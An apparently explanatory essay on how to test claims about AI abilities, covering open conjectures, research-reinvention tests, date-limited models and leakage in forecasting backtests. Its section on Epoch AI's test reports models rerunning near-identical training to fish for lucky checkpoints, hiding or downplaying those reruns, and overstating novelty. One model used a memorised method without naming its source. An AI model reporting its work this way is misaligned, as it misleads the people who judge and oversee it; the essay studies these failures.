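A counterexample to a badly worded conjecture is correct, and the author may welcome it, but it is poor evidence of research ability. Since these conjectures are only months old, a tester could ask their authors before the run which special cases they meant to exclude. Asking afterwards would be less reliable, because an author whose conjecture has just failed has a reason to say it meant something else.

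### What the missing expert check leaves open

No experts checked the 125 proposed resolutions. A fresh copy of the model that produced each one reviewed it, and about 105 (84%) passed. A copy of the same model may well miss the same mistakes, as o3-mini did when it marked its own olympiad proofs. Different models also disagree. In *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), four models judged GPT-6 Astra's answers to 82 open problems in mathematics and physics. Two counted nine problems as solved, one counted 13, and one counted 15.

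If all 105 approved resolutions were correct and faithful to the authors' intentions, the success rate would be 52.5%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points from sampling 200 conjectures. If experts accepted only half of them, the rate would be about 26%. The missing expert check therefore leaves much more uncertainty than the sample size does, and sampling 2,000 conjectures instead of 200 would barely help. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of newly solved problems.

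Experts could tell whether the share of sound resolutions was closer to 50% or to 90% by examining 30 of the 105, chosen at random. They should also check some of the rejected ones, since a reviewer can mistakenly reject a sound resolution.

### Selected successes and selected failures

One proof of an open conjecture is enough to refute the claim that a model cannot do that kind of reasoning, even if the company leaves out many failed attempts. Nobody can produce a long, computer-checked proof by luck. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an existence proof. With yes-or-no questions, by contrast, a tester could publish only the lucky guesses.

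The same proof can't show how often the model succeeds, how much a success costs on average, or whether the model would solve the next problem. Answering those questions requires data on every attempt, including the failed ones. OpenAI's August and October releases therefore refute claims of "cannot" equally well, but only the October release provides any basis for a success rate. That rate applies to the company's own list of 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues compare it with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, but readers can't tell whether the second set of problems was harder without knowing how OpenAI chose each set.

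Critics who publish failures have to meet the same standard. If a critic had picked one of Bloom's 68 conjectures at random and given GPT-6 Astra a single $300 attempt, the attempt would have had a 97% chance of failing. A report of that failure would be accurate, but the same model had settled two other conjectures on the same terms. One failure may be weak evidence even about the conjecture tested, since GPT-6 Astra failed in two of its three attempts at each of problems 548 and 571.

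Repeated attempts help a critic find a failure, just as they help a company find a success. A model that solves a problem on 90% of its attempts has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. A single failure would refute the claim that the model *always* solves the problem, but anyone who saw only that attempt would badly underestimate the model.

Failures on open conjectures are also weak evidence of a limitation because no human has solved these problems either. Some may be impossible to prove or disprove from the usual axioms. To show that models lack an ability that people have, a critic needs failures on problems that people have solved.

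## Reinventing a result the model has not seen

A reinvention test asks a model for something that people have already found but that was missing from its training data. This avoids a weakness of open conjectures, which is that people have not solved them either. Such a test suits the claim that language models cannot originate ideas and only recombine what they have read. First Proof gave its systems an exact statement to prove, whereas a reinvention test gives the model only a goal and leaves it to work out what to try.

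### Epoch AI's test

Developers often train a language model on programming or mathematics by letting it attempt a problem, checking the answer automatically, and rewarding or penalising the whole attempt. A single score gives little information about which part of a long answer was wrong. In January 2026, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduced SDPO, which also uses the text that often accompanies a failure, such as a program's error message. SDPO gives the model its own attempt again along with this text and trains it towards what it would now have written, so no stronger model is needed as a teacher.

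*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI used SDPO as the standard of comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and no internet access. Their task was to invent a post-training technique (one applied after pretraining) that would beat a strong existing baseline. The models had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

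A model's score was the share of SDPO's improvement over the baseline that its own method achieved. For example, if the baseline scored 50 points and SDPO scored 60, a method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the improvement.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared results at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all, according to Owen and Bye. Adjusting for training time cut Sol's score by more than half, so a tester should decide before the run whether to adjust for it.

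### Write-ups that hid the reruns

Both models also inflated their results. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention its own.

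The effect can be large. If a useless method's scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the average run by about 1.5 points. That would be 15% of SDPO's gain on the invented scale above. A tester can prevent this by training with the submitted method several times and averaging the scores.

The write-ups also overstated the methods' novelty. They described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work the models had relied on in their reasoning. The write-ups alone would have misled anyone judging originality, so Epoch AI's researchers had to check the code, runs and transcripts.

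### When newer models know the answer

OpenAI and Anthropic released new models before Epoch AI had finished writing up the test. Their more recent training data probably included the SDPO paper, and the models showed signs of having memorised its details. The test was therefore no longer clean for these models, less than a year after the paper appeared.

| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
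| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Memorised | Highest score, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Memorised | Tried SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments |
| Claude Fable 5, second test | Paper supplied | Below SDPO |

GPT-6 Astra based its method on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It did not mention SDPO when it presented the method, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memorisation. Astra may also be better than Sol at inventing methods, but comparing their scores can't show this, because Astra was newer and had also seen SDPO. To measure progress in invention, Epoch AI would need another result that neither model had seen.

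Even when Fable 5 received the paper, it did not match SDPO's score. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. This result weakens the first test as evidence about originality, because a model that falls short with the full method in front of it would probably also have fallen short if it had thought of SDPO itself.

The score also measures improvement rather than originality. A model could do well by carefully tuning known techniques, or badly with a new idea that doesn't work yet. Prime Intellect, an AI company, runs a contest-like test that explicitly measures improvement. Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. They start with a method that needs 3,290 steps and the information that a better one exists. The latest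 claimed record is 2,600. Agents have beaten expert humans at this kind of narrow optimisation, so poor results on Epoch AI's test don't mean that models are poor at AI research in general.

The comparison also lacks data on how researchers typically perform. SDPO is a published success, and nobody knows how many researchers spent a similar amount of computing on post-training ideas that failed. If most researchers with that budget would also have scored near zero, a score of 15% would not show that models lack something researchers typically have. Epoch AI could test this by giving the same baseline and budget to a few researchers who had not read the paper.

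Fable 5's result may also understate what the underlying model could do. A separate study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), reports that Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. That limit may have applied in Epoch AI's test.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues used research that was not yet public, so no model could have read the results, whatever its training cutoff. They took one central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was about personas, the characters a language model can take on, and how to control them. The second was how to detect when the nature of the data given to a model for tables has changed, which can make its predictions unreliable.

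The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, additional money for GPUs, and full access to the web. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then reviewed each paper on a six-point scale, giving the personas paper a 2 ("Reject") and the detector paper a 1 ("Strong Reject").

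The authors said that the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them quickly. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

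In both cases the agent had plausible ideas, then judged them on too little evidence and did not come up with good replacements. This failure is different from being unable to originate ideas. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call it a lack of creativity, poor judgment, or getting stuck on an early conclusion. Anyone testing a claim about originality should therefore have experts score the initial ideas separately from the finished paper.

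### What the reviewers knew

Several factors could have lowered the reviewers' scores. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. They had also spent months answering the same questions and might have preferred their own approach. Some of them helped run the study and are among its authors. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon begin runaway self-improvement, which they disclose as a possible source of bias.

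It probably didn't change the verdicts. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review. AI reviewers also noticed many of the faults the experts found, such as hand-picked examples. But the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, so it is unclear whether it would have recognised a good paper.

If the result were closer, the organisers would need a blind review. They could mix the agents' papers with human papers on the same questions, as the Miklós Schweitzer organisers did with AI-written olympiad solutions, and send them to experts from outside the project. The agents' dense writing might reveal which papers are theirs, so an editor would first have to rewrite all the papers in a similar style.

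During the runs, the organisers also fixed a bug in the harness, gave the agents another 24 hours after reading their first final drafts, and asked for a more readable rewrite. The extra day and the rewrite helped the agents, so neither weakens a negative result. If the papers had passed, a sceptic could reasonably have complained that the agents got a second chance.

### How far two questions can carry

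Before the runs, the median estimate among twelve of the study's coauthors was a 30% chance that a paper would receive at least a "weak accept". If the two outcomes were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time (0.7²) at that rate, and 90% of the time if the true chance were only 5%. The two rejections therefore favour 5% over 30% by less than two to one. On their own, two failures in two attempts are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 78%.

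The logs are better evidence than the count because they show how each attempt went wrong. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. Sol spent its $3,000 in a little over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the most promising one properly. It used real-world data, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes, but it also produced no new contribution. The failure on that question was therefore not specific to Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw.

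The predictions also showed one way in which coauthors had underestimated the agents. Nine of the 11 coauthors who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except the harness bug.

These questions will also stop being clean tests. The personas paper is already public, so future models may learn its findings in training. An agent with web access could look them up today.

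### Models that stop at a chosen year

Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a chosen year. The test stays valid as new papers come out, and later knowledge is absent from the training data. Telling an ordinary model to ignore that knowledge does not work reliably. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis has proposed an ambitious version, which would train a system on knowledge available up to 1911 and test whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would count success as artificial general intelligence.

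Some language models have been trained only on text from before a given date, but they are small and learned from far less text than ordinary models, which train on trillions of tokens. Ranke-4B, which a group around the University of Zurich announced in December 2025, has four billion parameters and comes in versions whose training data ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Each version learned from about 80 billion tokens. Talkie, from 2026, has 13 billion parameters and learned from about 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931.

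Neither model quite fits Hassabis's proposal. By 1930, books and newspapers had discussed general relativity for over a decade. The 1913 version of Ranke comes much closer, but that year Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a draft theory that already contained much of the mathematics. Even two extra years could therefore make the task considerably easier.

### Later knowledge in old text

A date limit works only if the dates are right. A library may list a journal under the year of its first issue, so a volume from 1925 appears in the catalogue as 1890. A reprint of an 1880 physics book may carry the original date but include an introduction or editor's footnotes from 1950 that explain which of the book's ideas turned out to be wrong. A few such passages could give away the answer to a test about one famous discovery, and nobody can read billions of words to find them.

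Even correctly dated text can reflect later knowledge. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, point out that later information may have influenced which old documents were selected. Their example is a collection of financial news that covers only companies that survived. In physics, libraries may have been more likely to digitise Einstein's early papers than those of forgotten rivals, which would direct a model towards the approach that succeeded.

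Sarkar and Vafa also suggest checking for leaks by asking about something that nobody could have known at the time. They gave an ordinary model records of company meetings from autumn 2019 and asked it for the risks of the coming year, and 6.8% of its answers mentioned COVID-19. For a 1911 model, a tester could ask about the sinking of the Titanic in 1912. A correct answer would prove that the training data included later text, but a wrong answer would not rule out a stray later footnote about relativity.

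Leakage can also occur after pretraining. A model needs examples of questions and answers to become a useful chatbot, and today those examples come from people who know modern physics or from models trained on it.

### Hints, and deciding what counts as success

The prompt can also supply the discovery. Asking a 1911 model to "describe gravity as the curvature of space and time" gives it Einstein's central idea. Even asking it to extend relativity to gravity identifies the problem to work on and implies that a solution exists. The tester can reduce these hints by taking questions from physics journals of 1911, including questions that led nowhere, and by writing every prompt before the run. Follow-up prompts can also give hints, because a tester who knows the theory may say "try again" only when the model goes in the wrong direction. A tester who runs the model 1,000 times and uses modern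 knowledge to pick the best answer also supplies part of the discovery.

"Deriving general relativity" also needs a precise pass mark. Much of the material was in print by 1911, including special relativity and the mathematics of curved spaces. The bending of starlight by the Sun would be a better test than the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had already measured the drift, so a model could pass by adjusting a theory to fit it. In 1911 Einstein predicted that starlight would bend by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but the finished theory gives about 1.7, and astronomers first measured the bending in 1919. A model that answered 0.83 might only be repeating Einstein's 1911 paper. A derivation that led to 1.7 would be strong evidence of a discovery, provided no later work had leaked to the model.

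### Why a failure would be hard to read

A small model trained on old text might fail either because it cannot originate ideas or because it cannot do physics at all. Sarkar and Vafa noted in 2024 that date-limited models were not trained at the scale of the largest models, and the limited supply of old text makes that hard to change. Researchers could generate more old-style training text with a modern model, but that might introduce modern knowledge.

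Two checks would make a failure more informative. The tester could first give the model the kind of physics exercises that students solved in 1911, with new numbers. If it can't do those, there is little point in asking it to derive general relativity. The tester could also train a second model of the same size on the same amount of modern text, including explanations of general relativity, and ask it to derive the bending of starlight. This is like giving Fable 5 the SDPO paper. If the second model also fails, the first model's failure is not evidence that it lacks originality.

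Less famous discoveries would make a better first test. A tester could choose twenty results from 1914 to 1920 that required only a page or two of reasoning from what physicists already knew, and count how many the 1913 model finds. A score of four out of twenty would measure partial ability, whereas a single attempt at general relativity would probably fail, and almost any explanation would fit that failure.

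## Asking models to forecast events that have already happened

Few groups can afford to train a model on old text alone. Most researchers who want to test forecasting instead run a backtest on an ordinary model, asking it to predict past events as if they had not happened yet. In December 2026, for example, they might ask the model to estimate, as of March 2026, the chance that a central bank would raise interest rates by June. They can score the answer immediately, whereas they can't score a forecast of next year's election until the election happens.

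The answers already exist, however, and can reach the model through the choice of questions, web search or its training data. Paleka and colleagues described these routes in June 2025, mostly with single examples. Later studies measured the leaks and found them common and large enough to make a poor forecaster look excellent.

### Questions that give away their own answers

Suppose that in 2021 somebody asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher running a backtest in 2025 includes the question because the Queen's death in 2022 settled it. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was "no". A model that has identified the test as a 2025 backtest can deduce this answer without any information about the Queen's health.

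Paleka and colleagues call this logical leakage. In one forecasting dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had an early answer of this kind, and in another at least 10% were trivial once the model knew that they had resolved. The remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer would be known by the test date. Under that rule, the question about the Queen could not be used until 2026.

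Questions written from news reports after the event can reveal their own answers. One dataset includes a question about whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset are too specific in this way, though they call the judgment subjective. Datasets built from news also leave out questions that people could reasonably have asked. If a company closes early in 2025, its revenue that autumn is zero, but few articles mention the company after it closes, so the dataset probably won't include a question about that revenue.

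A fixed rule for writing questions removes most of this bias. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, took many of their questions from calendars of scheduled announcements. One asks, as of 1 July 2026, whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the previous quarter. The rule would have produced the same question whatever the August announcement said. (They acknowledge that they wrote some of the other questions with the outcomes visible.)

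### Search results from after the cutoff

Forecasters need recent news, so researchers who test models on past events often let them search the web but restrict the results to pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They set the filter's cutoff to the day each question opened and collected 38,879 pages, about 100 per question. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about later events.

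For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong leak, enough to infer the answer or settle part of it. For 41%, at least one page stated the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81% and 55%. In the first version of their paper, El Lahib and colleagues counted only 457 pages that gave the answer away, or 1.2% of the total, but a search that returns 100 pages has many chances to include one.

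Later information got past the filter in four ways:

- Websites update old pages. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carry new links. A 2016 article about North Korea was itself harmless, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- Some pages show the wrong date. One claimed that its last update was in 2020, yet it reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
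- A missing event can be a clue. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answers the question of whether one would start by 2024.

To measure how leaks affect scores, El Lahib and colleagues gave different sets of pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With leak-free pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages (0.244) and barely better than always forecasting 50%. With only the strongly leaking pages, it scored 0.108.

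That comparison exaggerates the average effect on a backtest. All 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer away, and the model received the leaked pages without the dozens of harmless ones that would normally surround them. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) avoided both problems in a later experiment, reported in *ForecastGym*. They saved search results while questions were still open, then repeated the searches with date filters for 60 of the questions after the answers were known. Gemini 3.8 Flash made forecasts from each set of results.

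| Search results | Questions where results all but stated the answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Saved while the questions were open (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Serper, filtered afterwards | 43% | 0.194 |
| Tavily, filtered afterwards | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered afterwards | 92% | 0.080 |

(The 10% in the first row consists mostly of false alarms and answers that were already public.) Serper returns Google's results, and its improvement over the saved results was not statistically significant. The other two services improved the scores a great deal. Exa's filter removed every result with a late date but let through undated results, which made up 61% of its results.

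Search results can reveal a later event even if no page mentions it, because Google does not rank old pages as it would have at the time. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. A model reading those results would learn that the institute would become important.

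### What a training cutoff leaves out

Another safeguard is to ask only about events after the model's training cutoff, but a model may know about events later than its stated cutoff. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024 has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023 and asked again, it correctly answered 15 November, at a summit in San Francisco.

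The two governments' plans for that date became public only on 8 November, so the model may have learned the date from text newer than its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues admit that it may also have guessed, because newspapers were discussing a November visit in October. Some developers' stated cutoffs cover only pretraining, and later training can use newer material, such as users' ratings of answers. Developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, and a discrepancy of a few weeks hardly matters for that purpose.

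A model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff, but using it leaves fewer questions. Wang and colleagues pose all their questions as of 1 July 2026, before most of their models came out, so they rely on the stated cutoffs. As a check, they ran the models without search. The best one scored 55 on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, and they concluded that none of the models appeared to know the outcomes. A score of 55 rules out widespread recall, but it would be hard to distinguish a little forecasting skill from a few remembered answers.

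### Telling models to ignore what they know

If models could set aside later knowledge on request, researchers could use decades of past events to test forecasting. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they can in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 Metaculus questions. Of these questions, 201 resolved before the earliest model's cutoff and the other 276 resolved after the latest. They told every model to use only knowledge from before 2023.

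If the instruction had worked, the models would have done about equally well on both groups. It removed only 48% of their advantage on the events they had seen. The earlier questions were slightly easier for people, with Metaculus forecasters scoring 0.232 on them and 0.243 on the later ones. The instruction worked best for business questions, where it removed 91% of the advantage, and worst for politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder for models to suppress.

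They also asked the models to reason step by step and checked the reasoning for references to later events. The share of answers that passed was 98.8% for models trained specifically to reason and 98.2% for the others. Yet the reasoning models still had the larger advantage on events they had seen, 0.097 in Brier score compared with 0.067. When asked to estimate the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that ceasefires within a year are rare, suggested a starting figure of 10–20%, and then forecast 4%. Nothing in that reasoning refers to later events, but a reader can't tell from it whether the low figure came from sensible judgment or from knowing that the war went on.

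Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, added a useful check by first confirming that the model knew the answer. They asked for Meta's share price on a day in September 2023, then told the model to assume it was September 2022 and predict the same price. If the prediction came within 3% of the real price, they counted it as a leak. Leaks persisted across GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and across several styles of prompt. Few analysts can predict a share price that closely a year ahead, though an accurate forecast could occasionally be luck.

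### Two models with different cutoffs

The later questions might still have been harder for models but not for people. To rule this out, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, which resolved in the last three months of 2024.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Brier score, late 2024 questions | Brier score, questions after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.204 | 0.21 |
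| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2024 or January 2025 | 0.136 | 0.23 |

Both models answered the same questions, so the difference of 0.068 can't come from one model getting easier questions. DeepSeek's model also doesn't seem to be a better forecaster in general, since it did slightly worse on the questions that neither model should have seen.

The comparison assumes that the stated cutoffs are right. Li and colleagues give two cutoff dates for DeepSeek's model, but this matters little because, if the earlier one is correct, the training data covered fewer of the outcomes and the model's advantage on the rest must have been larger. GPT-5.1's cutoff matters more because the model came out in late 2025, so its release date cannot rule out training data about events in 2024.

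It also assumes that DeepSeek's model benefited from training on the outcomes and not from training on more information about the months before them. Its training data covered the autumn of 2024, including the campaigns, negotiations and price movements that led up to many of the answers, while GPT-5.1's data supposedly stopped in September. Someone who read the newspapers until December would forecast late December better than someone who stopped in September, even without seeing any answers.

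This advantage from recent knowledge can be large. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and split each set into an earlier and a later half. Relative to human forecasters, four of the five models did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Treating a drop in performance over time as proof of leakage would have wrongly flagged these four models, which could not have known the answers. Li and colleagues' difference of 0.068 is only slightly larger, so recent knowledge could explain most of it, though it may not, because the questions differ.

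A sudden drop at a model's own cutoff is better evidence, because background knowledge should go out of date gradually. Li and colleagues report drops of about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek's model, each at its own cutoff, but they used quarterly averages, which can make a steep decline look like a sudden one. Zhang and Stadie looked for drops within 90 days of the cutoff and found one of 0.078 for GPT-5.5, with only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Their tests of other models found no significant leakage at the cutoff, though they would probably have missed a leak much smaller than 0.05.

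The alternative is to compare the suspect model with a clean one. The two models can differ in skill, but the clean model's training data must contain none of the outcomes in the test, and the timing of a question must affect both models equally. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the clean model, a Qwen model appeared to have a leak of 0.055, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was too weak to benefit much from background knowledge. With a better-matched clean model, they found no significant leak.

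### Why more questions do not help

A backtest is supposed to measure the forecast that the same model would have made if its training had stopped on the forecast date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that nobody can recover this forecast from the answers of a model that has already seen the outcome.

Suppose a researcher tells a model trained on data up to 2023 to imagine that it is 2007 and asks whether American house prices will fall. If the model says yes, it may have analysed the market well or it may remember the crash. If it says no, it may have made an honest mistake or it may be imitating the forecasters of 2007. Neither answer shows what a model trained only on data up to 2007 would have forecast, and the researcher has no such model to compare against. Asking more questions of this kind doesn't help, because each answer is ambiguous in the same way.

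Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that several common remedies have the same problem. Further training to make a model forget may only suppress its recall of what it learned. Removing names and dates from a document doesn't reliably prevent recognition. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter of 2018 from a transcript with no names, places, dates or figures. A model's failure to identify a company is weak evidence of ignorance, because a different prompt might elicit the memory.

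Researchers also often add a small test on events after the cutoff and report similar accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 60% of 5,000 old questions and 54% of 50 new ones. The margin of error on the second figure is about 14 percentage points, so the model's real accuracy on new questions could be 60% or worse than a coin toss. If there are enough new questions to show whether accuracy differs, they should be the main test.

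The proof concerns a model's answers on their own, and outside information can help. To create a case with a known answer, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens, except that news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and left them out for the other. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score on its question by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063.

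Even a vague memory of an outcome can improve a model's forecasting score. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without any memory of it, and the event happens. Its Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, would be 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

### Frozen archives

The most promising fix for web search is to replace the live web with a store of old documents that nobody can edit. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) built one from 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, dated from January 2024 to January 2026. For each question, the software uses timestamps to exclude anything written from the forecast date onwards. This avoids the problems caused by updated pages, new links beside old articles and missing dates.

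They tested nine open-weight models on 216 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. This is some evidence that search without leaks can help a forecaster. Search hurt forecasts on entertainment questions, many of which asked whether a song would top the American chart. Most songs don't, but the models found enthusiastic fan posts and raised their forecasts.

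The way Ye and colleagues chose the questions weakens the result. They told a language model the outcome of each question, had it rate how strongly the Reddit posts supported that outcome, and kept only the questions with the strongest evidence. A model searching those posts is therefore more likely to find support for the right answer than it would be on an ordinary question. They also selected roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" outcomes, although 83% of the original questions had the answer "no". Giving every question in the original set a 17% chance of "yes" would have scored about 0.14, which is better than any model scored on the selected set. The scores can be used to compare models with and without search on these questions, but not to predict how the models would do on Polymarket as a whole.

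A frozen archive also doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Ye and colleagues dealt with this by using models older than the questions. To test a model from late 2026, they would need newer questions and newer Reddit posts to go with them.

Search rankings can reveal later knowledge even when the documents are old. Wang and colleagues point out that Bench to the Future, an earlier archive, stored its pages in advance but ranked them with a live Google search. Their archive ranks news articles by matching words, using statistics only from text that predates the forecast date. They supplement it with live web pages screened by a language model that sees neither the question nor the answer, and that model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. Hiding the answer from the screening model is a good precaution. In another system, a filter that knew the outcome removed a legitimate prediction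 about award nominations because the prediction had turned out to be right.

Screening still misses some leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 137 of 10,000 search results (1.37%) contained later facts after filtering. At that rate, if leaks are independent, a model that reads 50 results has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one, though many leaks will be irrelevant to the question. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), an audit flagged at least one result for 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, despite the precautions.

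Tao and colleagues save what four search services return every two days while a question is open, so they don't have to screen out later facts. Their first set holds about 131,000 results for 150 questions, in the order the services returned them. Researchers can later give the same results to several models, as long as those models came out before the questions opened. But somebody has to start collecting before anyone knows the answers, which removes much of the convenience of a backtest. A model could also forecast the questions while they are still open. Clean documents don't guarantee a realistic test, either. *FinForesight* (2026) says it remains unclear whether even well-controlled backtests reflect live performance across financial tasks.

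### Reasoning tests with web search

The same leaks affect tests of mathematics, medicine or science when the model can search the web. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, one of the older sets, the agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. On those questions it was right more than 95% of the time, and it often dropped its earlier line of reasoning after finding the answer.

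Comparing scores with and without search does not measure this leakage. The agent scored 72% on MedMCQA without search and 87% with it, but some of the improvement came from looking up medical facts, as a doctor might. The researchers estimated that leaks inflated scores by up to 4% on the sets they studied. A tester can get a better estimate by saving every search and every page the model opened, then having somebody check which pages contained the question or its answer. The model's written reasoning cannot replace these records, because it can look clean even when the model has leaked knowledge.

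Date filters can let later information through in mathematics, just as they can for news. If a solution came out in June, a search limited to May may still return a page that somebody updated in July. First Proof could allow internet access because the proofs were still unpublished. When a solution will soon be public, the tester can save search results beforehand and let every model use the same set, as Tao and colleagues do for forecasts.

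Something similar to logical leakage happens when a test contains only solved problems, because this reveals that each one has a solution, and often roughly how long it is. First Proof's contributors had to supply proofs of at most eight pages in the second batch, so a model with access to the rules could abandon any approach that would clearly take fifty. Researchers working on an unsolved problem have no such assurance. A tester can remove part of this hint by including false statements among the true ones and asking the model to decide which it can prove.

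## Live forecasting tournaments

In a live forecasting tournament, participants predict events that have not happened yet. No training text or search result can contain the outcome, so the leaks that spoil backtests cannot occur. The drawback is that nobody can score the forecasts until the outcomes are known.

Live forecasting tournaments started as a way to test human experts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck by how deeply respected analysts of the cold war disagreed with each other. His later tournaments identified superforecasters, people who are consistently among the most accurate, and AI systems now compete against them. People also forecast AI progress itself, so a claimed limitation can be tested by asking whether models will overcome it by a set date.

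### How a tournament works

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular tournament for bots, AI systems that forecast without human help. One question for spring 2026 was whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a public share offering with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before 15 March. Unlike "Will OpenAI go public soon?", this question specifies a document, a public source where anyone can look for it, and a deadline.

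Written rules don't prevent every dispute. Paleka and colleagues note that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially, and that an AI search tool used to settle questions in one dataset made errors on 1–5% of them. Organisers can annul a faulty question, but they should set out the grounds for doing so in the rules beforehand, because anyone who has seen the scores knows who would benefit.

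The organisers also need a full record of each forecaster's misses, including skipped questions. Metaculus ranks bots by their total score, so answering only a few questions tends to lower a bot's rank. One bot in the spring tournament had an average score good enough for the top five, but it finished 41st because it answered only 51 of 297 questions. ForecastBench, a continuous test of AI forecasters, lists only models that answer at least 95% of the questions and records any missing forecast as 50%.

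### Why honest probabilities score best

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The Brier score is proper, so a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening gets the best expected score by forecasting 70%.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
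| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
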